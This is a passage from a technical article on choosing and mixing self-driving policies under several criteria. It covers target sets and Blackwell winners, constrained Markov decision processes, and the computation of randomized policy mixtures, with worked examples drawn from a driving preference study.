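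Weights and thresholds are both special cases of stating which combinations of scores are acceptable. With two criteria, we can draw the possible combinations as points in a square. A weighted total with a pass mark accepts the points on one side of a straight line. Separate minimums accept a rectangle in the upper right corner. A designer can also combine the two, or use a curved boundary, for example by requiring the product of the scores to reach a pass mark.

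The researchers illustrate this with the comfort policy and the speed policy. One possible set requires at least 40% on both criteria, and another requires at least 30% on both and a combined score of at least 0.9. With the invented figures used earlier, the half-and-half mixture scores 35% and 65%, which is outside the first set but inside the second. Each base policy scores 20% on one criterion and 80% on the other, so it is outside both sets even though its combined score is also 1.0.

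Sometimes no policy or mixture of policies has scores in the acceptable set. The designer then needs a measure of how far a score vector is from the set. In the driving study, this distance is the smallest amount that, added to every score, makes the vector acceptable. If each score has its own minimum, the distance is the largest shortfall. If two scores must add up to 0.9 but only reach 0.8, the distance is 0.05, because adding 0.05 to each brings the sum to 0.9.

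The Blackwell winner is the mixture of policies that comes closest to the set of acceptable scores when each mixture is compared with the rival that puts its scores farthest from that set. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced target sets into game theory in 1956.

A strict order of priority doesn't fit this scheme well. Suppose a vector is acceptable if it ranks at least as high as some reference vector. If a vector ties with the reference on the top criterion, the tiniest improvement on that criterion would make it acceptable, however badly it scores on the others. Its distance from the acceptable set is therefore zero, and the lower criteria have no effect on that distance.

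### Why some winners are out of reach for weights

Proposition 1 of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues compares weights with target sets. It has two parts:

- For every set of weights, there is a target set that produces the same winners.
- For some preferences and some target sets, there is a single Blackwell winner that no weights single out.

The first part is fairly simple. Once the weights have reduced the criteria to one, there is always a von Neumann winner, a policy or mixture that gets at least half of the (weighted) vote against every rival. The matching target set is

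$$S_w=\Big\{z:\ \sum_j w_j z_j\ge \tfrac12\Big\}.$$

The von Neumann winner's score vectors all lie in this set, so its distance is zero, and no mixture can do better than that.

For the second part, the researchers use two completely opposed policies. Suppose everyone finds Policy 1 more comfortable and Policy 2 faster, and the target set requires at least half the votes on both criteria. A mixture that draws Policy 1 with probability $p$ has its weakest scores against Policy 1 on comfort, where it wins $p/2$ of comparisons, and against Policy 2 on speed, where it wins $(1-p)/2$. Raising one score lowers the other, so the best choice is $p=\tfrac12$, where both are 25%. This half-and-half mixture is the only Blackwell winner, although it misses the target by 25 percentage points.

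No choice of weights singles out this mixture. If comfort has more weight than speed, Policy 1 has the highest total, and if speed has more, Policy 2 does. With equal weights, both policies and all their mixtures tie. As described earlier, a mixture's weighted total is an average of the two policies' totals, so it can at best tie with the better one. But a mixture's worst score can be higher than either policy's worst score, because shifting the probability between the policies raises one score while lowering the other.

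With three or more base policies, the weighted winner can also be a mixture, because the weighted comparisons can form a cycle in which each policy loses to another. Proposition 1 shows only that weights can't reach every winner that a target set can. How often this limitation matters depends on people's preferences.

### The sets and weights in the driving study

For their study, Bhatia and colleagues chose two target sets. With $z_1$ to $z_5$ for the scores on C1 to C5, they are:

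$$S_1:\quad z_1\ge0.3,\; z_2\ge0.3,\; z_3\ge0.2,\; z_4\ge0.3,\; z_5\ge0.4$$

$$S_2:\quad z_1,\dots,z_5\ge0.25 \;\text{ and }\; z_1+z_5\ge0.9$$

In $S_1$, the highest minimum is for collision risk and the lowest is for quickness, because the researchers wanted to favour safer policies. The individual minimums in $S_2$ are mostly lower, but a policy's scores for low aggression and low collision risk must add up to 0.9. A policy that scores 0.35 on one of these can compensate with 0.55 on the other.

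Comparing Policy B, whose score vector is (0.30, 0.30, 0.89, 0.32, 0.32), with Policy C shows the difference. B meets every minimum in $S_1$ except the one for collision risk, which it misses by 0.08. It meets all five minimums in $S_2$, but its scores on C1 and C5 add up to 0.62, which leaves it 0.14 from the set. B's large advantage over C in quickness makes no difference in either case.

For comparison, the researchers also tried nine sets of weights. They derived three from the participants' answers:

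- The first set is the average importance that participants gave each criterion, which came to 0.21, 0.19, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22 for C1 to C5.
- The second comes from a regression that finds the weights whose totals best reproduce the shares in the overall comparisons.
- The third first gives each policy one strength score per criterion and one overall, using the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In this model, the chance that policy $i$ beats policy $j$ is $e^{v_i}/(e^{v_i}+e^{v_j})$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their strengths. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the overall strengths.

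The researchers fixed the other six before collecting any data:

| Weights | C1 less aggressive | C2 predictable | C3 quick | C4 conservative | C5 low collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth set | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fifth set | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Sixth set | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Seventh set | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Eighth set | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
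| Ninth set | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Policy C won under all nine. It was also the von Neumann winner in the overall comparisons, but it misses both target sets because only 11% of people thought it was quicker than B.

The agreement among the nine is less impressive than it sounds, because none of the six fixed sets gives quickness more than 0.30, and C loses heavily only on quickness. If we divide the remaining weight equally among the other four criteria, the published shares imply that C loses to B once quickness gets more than about 0.33. At 0.35, B narrowly beats C, C beats E, and E narrowly beats B, so the weighted winner is a mixture. Above about 0.37, B beats every other policy. These margins are much smaller than the sampling error, so the exact figures are unreliable. But a designer who cared mostly about arriving soon could have chosen weights that favoured B.

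### Who chooses the set

Three of the four referees of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues raised concerns about the choice of target set. One called it problematic and wondered whether people could supply the set themselves. Another pointed out that the choice of set affected whether the computed mixture beat the overall von Neumann winner in the study. A third called the method "ad-hoc" because the designer fixes the set in advance and the paper gives no reason for the numbers in the set.

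The objection is largely right. The researchers don't explain why the minimum for collision risk is 0.4 rather than 0.35, and the mixtures computed from $S_1$ and $S_2$ did very differently when people compared them with Policy C. The researchers fixed both sets before collecting the data, so they couldn't adjust them to get a favourable result, but the sets may still describe what riders want poorly.

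The third referee suggested looking for Pareto-optimal policies instead, to avoid having to choose a target set. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is better on one criterion and at least as good on the others. The researchers replied that this criterion doesn't determine which policy to use, because there are usually many Pareto-optimal ones. In the example of the two opposed policies, each policy and every mixture of them is Pareto optimal, since more comfort always means less speed. A target set provides a way to choose among them. The researchers added that for any preferences, some target set has exactly the Pareto-optimal policies as its Blackwell winners, so a designer with no further preference loses nothing by using one.

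The referee was not persuaded, objecting that a predefined linear combination of criteria couldn't resolve the conflict and that there was still no guidance on choosing the weights. The first objection seems to misread the proposal, because target sets are meant to go beyond linear combinations. The second still applies, because the reply shows that somebody has to choose the target set but doesn't explain who should choose it or how.

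The other methods have the same problem. Someone chose NAVSIM's weights, which count progress two and a half times as much as lane keeping, and someone has to rank the rules in a rulebook. A target set at least makes the decision explicit, in terms a regulator or rider could dispute.

Bhatia and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, and argue that this suits fields like medical diagnosis, where experts have to weigh such trade-offs anyway. Censi and colleagues think the priorities for safety and liability should instead come from national or global regulation after public debate, and that "it should not be up to engineers" to set them. Manufacturers could then set the less important priorities themselves. Their approach seems more appropriate for a car that shares the road with people who never agreed to its design, although a public debate would have to produce numbers before anyone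 could compute a mixture from them.

A designer could ask people directly which score vectors are acceptable. Each "yes" would also cover every vector that is at least as good on all criteria, so a few answers might cover much of the set. But this is harder than asking people to compare drives. A score vector describes how a whole population votes, and it's hard for one person to say whether it is acceptable that only 30% of people find a car more predictable than its rival. People would also disagree. A set that contains only what everyone accepts could be very small, and a set of everything that a majority accepts may not be convex.

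Bhatia and colleagues list the automatic choice of a target set as an open question. Some later work on human judgments of driving instead trains a model to imitate those judgments. Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to pick the better of two trajectories. Its choices matched their annotator's on 76% of the test pairs. However, none of the 4,564 training pairs had human labels. For 2,626 of them, Song and colleagues assumed that the human driver's path was better, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. Even a perfect model of this kind would only identify the better of two trajectories, and both might be unacceptable.

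## Checking whether one policy is enough

Where the policies' results lie relative to the target set determines whether a single policy can meet it or only a mixture can.

### Policies as points

*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives the example of a commuter during a rail strike. The commuter wants to reach work within 40 time units (say, minutes) as often as possible and to have a short journey on average. Always waiting for the train keeps the average short but makes the commuter late too often. Trying the train twice and then taking the bicycle is punctual enough but slower on average. No fixed plan gets the commuter to work on time in more than 90% of cases with an average journey of less than 27 minutes. Choosing at random between these two plans achieves both, if the probabilities are right.

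Each plan is a point on a chart whose axes are the share of on-time arrivals and the average journey time. A mixture of two plans lies on the straight line between their points, and the probability of choosing each plan determines where. Mixtures of three plans fill a triangle. With more plans, the mixtures fill the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. The acceptable results also form a region on the chart. If that region crosses a line between two points but contains none of the points, only a mixture is acceptable. If it lies entirely outside the hull, no plan or mixture is acceptable.

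Main and Randour prove that, with $d$ criteria, a mixture of at most $d+1$ fixed policies can match the expected values of any randomized policy, as long as those values are always finite. A developer who limits average travel time, braking and distance from the lane centre would need to mix at most four policies, even with thousands to choose from.

Linear weighting, by contrast, never singles out a mixture of policies, such as 30% of one and 70% of another. The weights set the angle of a straight line, which the developer slides across the chart towards better results until it is about to leave the hull. The last point it touches is normally a corner, which represents a single policy. If the line is parallel to an edge, it touches the whole edge at once, so the policies at both ends tie with each other and with all their mixtures.

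A strict order of priority doesn't either. Main and Randour show that for any randomized plan there is a fixed plan that ranks at least as high. With expected costs, then, the need for randomness comes from setting separate limits on several criteria. (With pairwise comparisons, as mentioned earlier, a weighted winner can also be a mixture if the policies beat each other in a cycle.)

### The second target set in the driving study

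Pairwise comparisons complicate this check because a policy has a different score vector against each rival. A mixture's score vector against each rival is the average of its base policies' vectors against that rival, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. These probabilities are the same for every rival, and the average must be in the target set for each one.

The set $S_2$ of Bhatia and colleagues requires at least 0.25 on every criterion and at least 0.90 for C1 (less aggressive) plus C5 (lower collision risk). The published tables make it possible to check each base policy against it. The results below come from that arithmetic, not from the paper, and they rely on the linearity assumption for mixtures. Two of the requirements are enough to rule out all five policies:

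| Policy | Quickness against B (needs 0.25) | C1 plus C5 against C (needs 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Policy C is cautious enough but too slow. Policy E is quick enough, but its two caution scores against C are both 0.43, which is 0.04 below the requirement. A fails both requirements, B fails on caution and D fails on quickness.

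C and E fail on different requirements, and each passes all the others, so a mixture of the two is promising. If the car draws C with probability $q$ and E otherwise, the conditions are

$$0.11q+0.32(1-q)\ge0.25 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.00q+0.86(1-q)\ge0.90.$$

The first holds when $q$ is at most 0.333 and the second when $q$ is at least 0.286. Any mixture that puts a probability from 0.286 to 0.333 on C and the rest on E meets every requirement in $S_2$. R2, the mixture that Bhatia and colleagues computed for this set, nearly has this form, with 0.31 on C, 0.65 on E and the remaining 0.04 spread over the other three. It only just meets the requirements, with predicted scores of 0.252 and 0.902 in the two columns.

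No weighting of the two columns gives this mixture a higher total than every other option. C has the highest total when the weight on quickness is below 0.40, E when it is between 0.40 and 0.57, and B when it is above 0.57. At exactly 0.40, C and E both total 0.644, and so do all their mixtures, including those that fail.

On the measured shares, a mixture meets the target and no base policy does, but it is much less clear that this is true of the population. E is only 0.02 from the set, because adding 0.02 to each of its two caution scores would be enough. With 44 answers per pair, the sum of the two scores has a standard error of about 0.11 if the answers to the two questions are independent, and more if they tend to agree. Two more answers in E's favour, out of 88, would have put E inside the set.

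The mixture's success is equally uncertain. Of all mixtures of the five, the one with the largest margin puts about 32% on C and 68% on E, and it would still pass if every score were 0.0025 lower. In a rough calculation with the measured shares as the best guess and independent, normally distributed errors, the chance that the true shares meet both requirements is about 30% for E alone and about 28% for the mixture. If E's shortfall is real, confirming it at two standard errors would take about 1,200 people. Confirming the mixture's margin would take around 70,000.

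The calculation illustrates how a mixture of policies can succeed when each policy in it fails, but the study doesn't show that people's preferences made a mixture necessary here.

### The Blackwell winner

As a formula, the definition that Bhatia and colleagues give of the Blackwell winner is

$$\pi^*\in\arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\rho\big(P(\pi,\pi'),S\big), \qquad \rho(u,S)=\min_{v\in S}\lVert u-v\rVert.$$

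Here $P(\pi,\pi')$ is the score vector of mixture $\pi$ against rival $\pi'$, and $\rho$ is the distance from a score vector to the target set of acceptable ones. The inner maximum finds each mixture's worst rival, the one that makes this distance largest, and the outer minimum picks the mixture whose largest distance is smallest. Rivals can be mixtures too, but if the target set is convex, at least one base policy is as bad a rival as any mixture. With five base policies, five distances are therefore enough to judge a candidate.

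The published shares give these worst distances for the base policies, again by separate arithmetic:

| Policy | Distance from $S_1$ | Distance from $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| E | 0 | 0.02 |

Policy E's distance from $S_1$ is zero, so it meets that target set without mixing. Its lowest scores on C1 to C5 are 0.43, 0.41, 0.32, 0.41 and 0.43, all above the minimums of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. R1, the mixture that Bhatia and colleagues report for $S_1$, nevertheless uses all five policies, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.15, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.31 for A to E.

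R1 isn't a mistake. Its predicted scores also lie inside $S_1$, so its distance is zero as well, and the definition treats every mixture at distance zero as an equally good winner. R1 is simply one of many. But it spends 15% of its draws on Policy D, which the researchers designed to steer towards obstacles, when a single policy would have met the same requirements. (When people later compared the two, most preferred E.)

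The developers could have avoided this by checking the base policies before computing a mixture, or by adding a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the winner that uses the fewest policies. Sampling error also matters, because E passes the minimum for collision risk against C by only 0.03. R1's smallest margin is only slightly larger, at about 0.036, so the extra policies add little protection against errors in the data.

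### When no mixture reaches the target

In the earlier example of two completely opposed policies, Policy 1 wins every comparison on comfort, Policy 2 wins every comparison on speed, and the target is half the votes on both criteria. An equal mixture of the two cuts the worst shortfall from 0.5 to 0.25, but no mixture can remove it, because getting half the votes on comfort against Policy 1 requires always using Policy 1, and getting half on speed against Policy 2 requires always using Policy 2.

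The order of choice matters in this example. If the developers knew the rival's mixture in advance, they could always meet the target by copying it, which would tie at 50% on both criteria. But no single choice meets the target against every rival.

With only one criterion, this can't happen. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a founding result of game theory, says that with a single score it makes no difference who chooses first:

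$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi,\pi')=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi}P(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12.$$

The left side is what a mixture can guarantee when the rival chooses last, and the right side is what it can get when the rival chooses first. When the rival chooses first, copying it always secures a tie, so by the theorem some mixture, called the von Neumann winner, secures at least a tie even when the rival chooses last. The theorem also applies to any weighted total of comfort and speed, because a total is a single score, but the winner depends on the weights. A target with separate minimums for comfort and speed effectively requires one mixture to succeed for all weights at once, which neither policy nor any mixture of them can do.

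Blackwell's answer was to let the players meet repeatedly and judge the average. Shimkin (2018), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, states the 1956 theorem in modern terms. Two players, an agent and "Nature", choose actions in each round $t$, and the agent receives a vector of scores $r(x_t,j_t)$, where $x_t$ is the agent's mixture and $j_t$ is Nature's action. A target set is approachable if the agent has a strategy that brings the running average

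$$\bar r_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,j_t)$$

ever closer to the set, whatever Nature does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when the agent could reach it in a single round by responding to any known mixture of Nature's. The opposed policies meet this condition, since copying is always a valid response.

The strategy works by correcting whatever is behind. After each round, the agent finds the acceptable vector nearest to the current average. The direction from one to the other shows which criteria fall short and by how much, and the agent turns it into weights for the next round. Suppose the agent begins with Policy 2 and Nature with Policy 1, so that the agent scores 0 on comfort and 1 on speed. Comfort is behind, so the agent switches to Policy 1, which at least ties on comfort against either policy. If Nature stays with Policy 1, every later round is a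 tie on both criteria. The agent's average for comfort after $T$ rounds is then

$$\tfrac12-\frac{1}{2T},$$

or 0.45 after 10 rounds and 0.495 after 100. If Nature changes to Policy 2, speed eventually falls behind, and the agent changes as well. In general, the distance to the target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

Approachability is weaker than what a designer of mixtures needs. Bhatia and colleagues call a target achievable if a single mixture, chosen once, meets it against every rival. They prove that a target can be approachable without being achievable, using the two opposed policies as their example. Blackwell's agent watches the other player and adjusts after every round. The developers use Blackwell's target set, but they fix the probabilities before anyone compares the policies. They can't react to a rival, so his guarantee doesn't apply and the shortfall of 0.25 remains.

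The difficulty comes from the rival, so it disappears when the criteria are physical quantities. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) uses "approachability" to mean finding a policy whose expected totals lie as close as possible to a convex target set. Its method trains a series of policies, each with weights that emphasize the totals currently off target, much like Blackwell's agent, and returns a mixture that picks one of these policies with equal probability. The mixture's expected totals equal the average over the series, so with no opponent to adapt to, the mixture is a good single choice if the long-run average is good. A designer who limits average braking and travel time therefore faces an easier problem than one who requires a share of votes against every rival.

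### How much randomness limits can require

So far, we have only asked whether a policy on a fixed list is good enough. A developer could also train a new policy, and one that behaves somewhere between C and E might meet $S_2$ on its own. The theory of constrained Markov decision processes covers the case where any policy is available.

A Markov decision process describes driving as a series of steps. At each step the car is in some state, which contains everything relevant about the situation, and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. In the version with limits, the aim is to

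$$\text{minimize } \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,u)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\beta_l(x,u)]\le\gamma_l,\quad l=1,\dots,L,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action, $c$ the main cost, and each $\beta_l$ another cost with its own average limit $\gamma_l$.

Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, point out that some deterministic policy is always optimal without the limits. This may no longer be true once the limits are added. For a finite number of states, Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard result that the optimal policy randomizes in at most $L$ states, where $L$ is the number of limits. With three limits, a car with a million possible states needs to choose its action randomly in at most three of them.

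For example, staying behind the cyclist in the earlier scene delays the car by 18 seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that overtaking causes no delay but puts the car in the oncoming lane for 5 seconds, and that the designer limits time in that lane to an average of 2 seconds per encounter. If all encounters are identical, a deterministic policy must either always overtake, which breaks the limit, or never overtake, which delays the car by 18 seconds each time. Overtaking with a probability of 0.4 uses exactly the 2 seconds allowed and reduces the average delay to 10.8 seconds.

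Now suppose the car can distinguish two equally common kinds of encounter, one where overtaking takes 3 seconds in the oncoming lane and one where it takes 7. Overtaking in all the short cases uses 1.5 seconds of the average allowance, and the remaining 0.5 seconds is enough to overtake in one out of seven of the long cases. The average delay falls to about 7.7 seconds. Because there is only one limit, the car randomizes in only one of the two states, as the theorem allows. The extra information reduced the delay more than the randomness did, because it let the car overtake mostly in the cases that used less of the allowance.

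Ruling out randomness also makes a finite problem harder to compute. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding the best deterministic policy under limits is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the policy may randomize, the same problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. A solution may therefore be randomized as much because that makes it easier to compute as because the driving task requires it.

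### Incidental detail as the coin

In real traffic, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the car almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, which changes the result.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study processes in which no single state ever has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. They call such processes atomless. For these, they prove that for every policy, however it randomizes, there is a deterministic policy with the same expected total on every criterion. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of all score combinations that any policy can produce, and $\mathcal V^{\mathbb F}$ is the set that deterministic policies can produce, then

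$$\mathcal V^{\mathbb F}=\mathcal V.$$

With finitely many states and actions, $\mathcal V^{\mathbb F}$ is a finite set of points, and $\mathcal V$ is their convex hull. In the atomless case, deterministic policies alone achieve every point in $\mathcal V$.

The theorem also requires a finite number of criteria, bounded rewards at each step, fixed probabilities for the starting states, and a constant discount factor that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A more general version replaces discounting with the condition that the process ends and that long runs are uniformly rare under all policies, which reasonably describes a car trip.

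The proof is difficult, but the idea is simple. In the earlier example of identical encounters, the car should overtake 40% of the time. In reality, the distance to the bicycle differs slightly each time, so the car could overtake if the distance in millimetres ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3, and otherwise stay behind. The last digit is about equally likely to take any of its ten values and has practically nothing to do with risk or delay. The car therefore overtakes in about 40% of encounters, with the same average risk and delay as if it chose at random. The policy is still deterministic, because it always does the same thing in exactly the same situation.

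For a single decision, Lyapunov's convexity theorem makes this exact. Each set $B$ of situations has a probability and contributes a certain amount to each expected cost if the car overtakes in precisely those situations. Write these amounts as $\mu_1(B),\mu_2(B)$ and so on. If no single situation contributes anything by itself, Lyapunov's theorem says that the combinations of amounts that different sets can produce form a convex region. The empty set contributes nothing, and the set $X$ of all situations contributes the full totals. Everything on the line between these two points must also be possible, including the point 40% of the way along:

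$$\mu_l(B)=0.4\,\mu_l(X)\quad\text{for every } l.$$

A single set of situations therefore accounts for exactly 40% of the probability and 40% of every cost. Feinberg and Piunovskiy credit Dvoretzky and co-authors with first applying this argument to decisions, in one-step problems. Problems with a sequence of steps are harder because each action changes which situations the car meets next.

### Whether driving needs randomness

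If the theorem's conditions hold on real roads, a driving policy can meet average limits without choosing actions at random. Rozada and colleagues call the atomless condition mild in practice, because random disturbances are common in physical systems. They also argue for deterministic policies on the grounds that acting at random is often unacceptable where safety is at stake. Their method trains deterministic policies directly, and they demonstrate it on robot navigation and fluid control.

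But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable deterministic policy exists. That policy might be very odd, with a decision that flips from one millimetre to the next. A neural network would probably struggle to learn such a rule, and sensor noise would hide such small differences anyway. The convergence proof of Rozada and colleagues also assumes that, after an adjustment, the expected score is a concave function of the action, so an action halfway between two others scores at least the average of their two scores. That is plausible for how hard to brake. It fails for choices like whether to overtake or stay behind, where a mixture is most tempting, because going halfway leaves the car on the centre line.

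A car that overtakes according to the last digit of a distance is open to the same objections as one that draws a random number. It is just as unpredictable to the cyclist and the passengers, and two practically identical encounters can still end differently for no defensible reason. If the designer finds that unacceptable, the decision should depend on something relevant, such as how long the car would have to spend in the oncoming lane.

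The theorem also doesn't cover the requirements in the driving study. It applies to expected totals of rewards that the car collects at each step. The study's scores are shares of people who preferred one set of recordings to another, and a person's judgment of several whole recordings need not be a sum over steps. A simulator can also lack the incidental variation needed to replace the coin. If every run starts from the same state and the traffic always moves the same way, a developer may need a random draw to get a mixture's results.

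## Computing the mixture

Computing a mixture is easier when the base policies already exist. The driving study started with five finished policies and a table of comparisons, so the only unknowns were five probabilities. If developers also have to train the policies, they don't know in advance which ones will be worth mixing, and each attempt requires a training run.

### Probabilities for a fixed set of policies

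The inputs are the preference tensor, the target set and a way of measuring distance. Bhatia and colleagues prove that if the target set is convex, a mixture's worst distance from it is a convex function of the probabilities. A mixture's score vector against any one rival is a weighted average of its base policies' vectors. Distance from a convex set is a convex function, so the average of two score vectors is never farther from the set than the average of their distances. The worst distance is the maximum of these convex functions over all rivals, so it is also convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps ends up near the best mixture, wherever it starts.

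Bhatia and colleagues do this with the exponentiated-gradient update,

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)=\frac{\pi_t(i)\,e^{-\eta g_t(i)}}{\sum_{j}\pi_t(j)\,e^{-\eta g_t(j)}},$$

where $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability of base policy $i$ in round $t$, $g_t(i)$ is the rate at which the worst distance grows as that probability rises, and $\eta$ is the step size. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one again.

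To find $g_t$, the algorithm picks the base policy against which the current mixture's score vector is farthest from the target set. It then finds the vector in the target set nearest to that score vector. The difference between the two vectors shows on which criteria the mixture falls short. The algorithm shifts probability from the other base policies to those that do well on these criteria against the chosen policy.

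We can follow two rounds by hand with the published shares and the set $S_2$, which requires at least 0.25 on every criterion and a total of at least 0.90 for low aggression and low collision risk. If each policy starts at 20%, the mixture's worst rival is C, against which the two caution scores total 0.848, and the distance to $S_2$ is 0.026. We use a step size of 5, which is large but makes the changes easy to see. C rises to 28% and B drops to 11%. The caution scores now total 0.882, but because the mixture contains less of B, the mixture's quickness score against B has fallen from 0.254 to 0.219, which is 0.031 below the minimum. B is now the worst rival, and the next update raises its probability to 35%.

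Because of these swings, the algorithm returns the average of the probabilities over all rounds, not the last set. After $T$ rounds, the average's worst distance exceeds the best possible one by at most

$$k^{1/q}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{T}},$$

for $d$ policies and $k$ criteria, where $q$ identifies the type of distance ($q=2$ is ordinary straight-line distance). With five policies, five criteria and straight-line distance, an error of 0.01 takes about 161,000 rounds. That sounds like a lot, but each round is only some arithmetic on a table of 125 numbers.

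This guarantee requires a smooth distance, but the study used the largest shortfall, which isn't smooth. Bhatia and colleagues also give a slower algorithm that covers this case. It compares the worst distance at two nearby points and moves towards the better one, so it needs only the distance to the target set, not the nearest acceptable vector.

For target sets with flat sides, such as both sets in the study, there is a simpler way. With a minimum $b_j$ on each criterion, the problem is a linear program:

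$$\text{minimize } s\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi(i)\,p(i,i';j)+s\ge b_j\quad\text{for every rival } i' \text{ and criterion } j.$$

Here $s$ is the amount to add to every score, and the probabilities $\pi(i)$ must be non-negative and add up to one. For $S_1$, this gives 25 inequalities in six unknowns, which standard software solves exactly. If $s$ can be negative, the program also breaks ties by picking the mixture that meets the target by the largest margin. For $S_2$, that is the earlier mixture of about 32% C and 68% E.

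The choice of algorithm may also explain the small weights in the published mixtures, such as R2's 1% each on A and B and 2% on D. An exponentiated-gradient algorithm multiplies each positive probability by a positive number, which never produces zero, so it leaves a little of every policy in the result.

The calculation can fail if the target set isn't convex. Suppose a designer accepts any policy that wins 60% of comparisons on quickness or 60% on collision risk. The algorithm may then settle near one of these two regions when the other is easier to reach. More often, though, the inputs will cause the problem. The algorithm relies on the linearity assumption without testing it, and reducing the algorithm's error to 0.01 gains little when errors in the measured shares could be many times larger.

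### Training policies under limits

Le and colleagues start without finished policies. They have a record of past driving, a main cost to minimize, and a limit on each of several other costs. The record may come from policies that broke the limits. Their method puts a price on each limited cost and trains a policy to minimize the total:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=C(\pi)+\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,\big(G_l(\pi)-\tau_l\big),$$

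where $C$ is the main cost, $G_l$ is a limited cost, $\tau_l$ is its limit and $\lambda_l$ is its price. For fixed prices, this is linear weighting, and any standard training method will do. But the developers don't have to guess the weights, because the algorithm adjusts them. Each round has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the recorded data to minimize the priced cost.
2. Estimate this policy's main cost and each of its limited costs.
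3. Average the estimates over all rounds so far, which gives the expected costs of a mixture that draws each round's policy with equal probability.
4. Stop if this mixture is close enough to the best possible one.
5. Otherwise, raise the price of any limited cost on which the latest policy went over its limit, lower the others, and start again.

The price change uses the exponentiated-gradient formula from the fixed-policy case, but applies it to prices instead of probabilities. The prices, together with an unspent remainder, always add up to a fixed budget $B$. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign that would make the price of a violated limit fall. It looks like a misprint.)

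To decide when to stop, the algorithm compares two penalized costs. The first is the mixture's penalized cost when all the allowed penalty weight is on its worst violation. The second is the lowest penalized cost that any policy can reach under the average penalty weights so far, which the algorithm finds by training another policy. If the two are nearly equal, no policy or mixture could do much better within the limits.

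### Why the average can meet a limit that single rounds break

The earlier example of overtaking a cyclist shows why the method returns the policies from all the rounds. Staying behind adds 18 seconds of delay, overtaking puts the car in the oncoming lane for 5 seconds, and the limit is an average of 2 seconds in that lane. The two choices score the same when the penalty for each second in the oncoming lane equals 3.6 seconds of delay. The trained policy always overtakes if the penalty is lower and always stays behind if it is higher.

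Suppose the price starts at 3.7 and changes after each round by 0.2 times the excess over the limit. (Le and colleagues describe a version with additive changes like these in their appendix.)

| Round | Price | Trained policy | Seconds in oncoming lane | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | stays behind | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 3.3 | overtakes | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | stays behind | 0 | 18 |
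| 4 | 3.5 | overtakes | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | stays behind | 0 | 18 |

After round 5, the penalty is back at 3.7 and the pattern repeats. The policies from rounds 2 and 4 break the limit, and the others leave the allowance unused. A mixture of all five overtakes 40% of the time, which uses exactly the allowance. Tuning the penalty better wouldn't help, because no penalty makes training produce a policy that overtakes 40% of the time. If the developers kept only the policy from round 5, the car would never overtake.

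By the same reasoning, the price after any number of rounds $T$ is the starting price plus 0.2 times the sum of all the excesses. Since the price stays close to 3.6, this sum can't keep growing, so the average excess shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

Le and colleagues prove a version of this for their full method. The number of rounds grows with $B^2/\omega^2$, where $B$ is the cap on the total penalty weight and $\omega$ is the gap allowed by the stopping test, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. A small $B$ saves rounds but may keep the penalty weights too low to enforce the limits. The individual policies can be of any kind, including neural networks, because allowing mixtures makes the problem convex. But the proof assumes that training in each round comes close to the best policy for the current weights, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

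### Estimating costs from recorded driving

The price method needs an estimate of how much each new policy would brake or drift from the lane centre, but the policy can't be tested on the road. Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation to make this estimate from data on what other policies did.

The data consist of recorded steps. Each contains a situation $x$, the action $a$ that the car took, the cost $c$ and the next situation $x'$. The aim is to learn a function $Q(x,a)$, the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following the new policy $\pi$ from then on. Starting from any initial guess $Q_0$, the algorithm computes a target for every recorded step,

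$$y=c+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}\big(x',\pi(x')\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. It then fits a new function $Q_k$ to these targets by ordinary regression and repeats. The policy's estimated cost is the average of $Q(x,\pi(x))$ over the situations in which trips begin.

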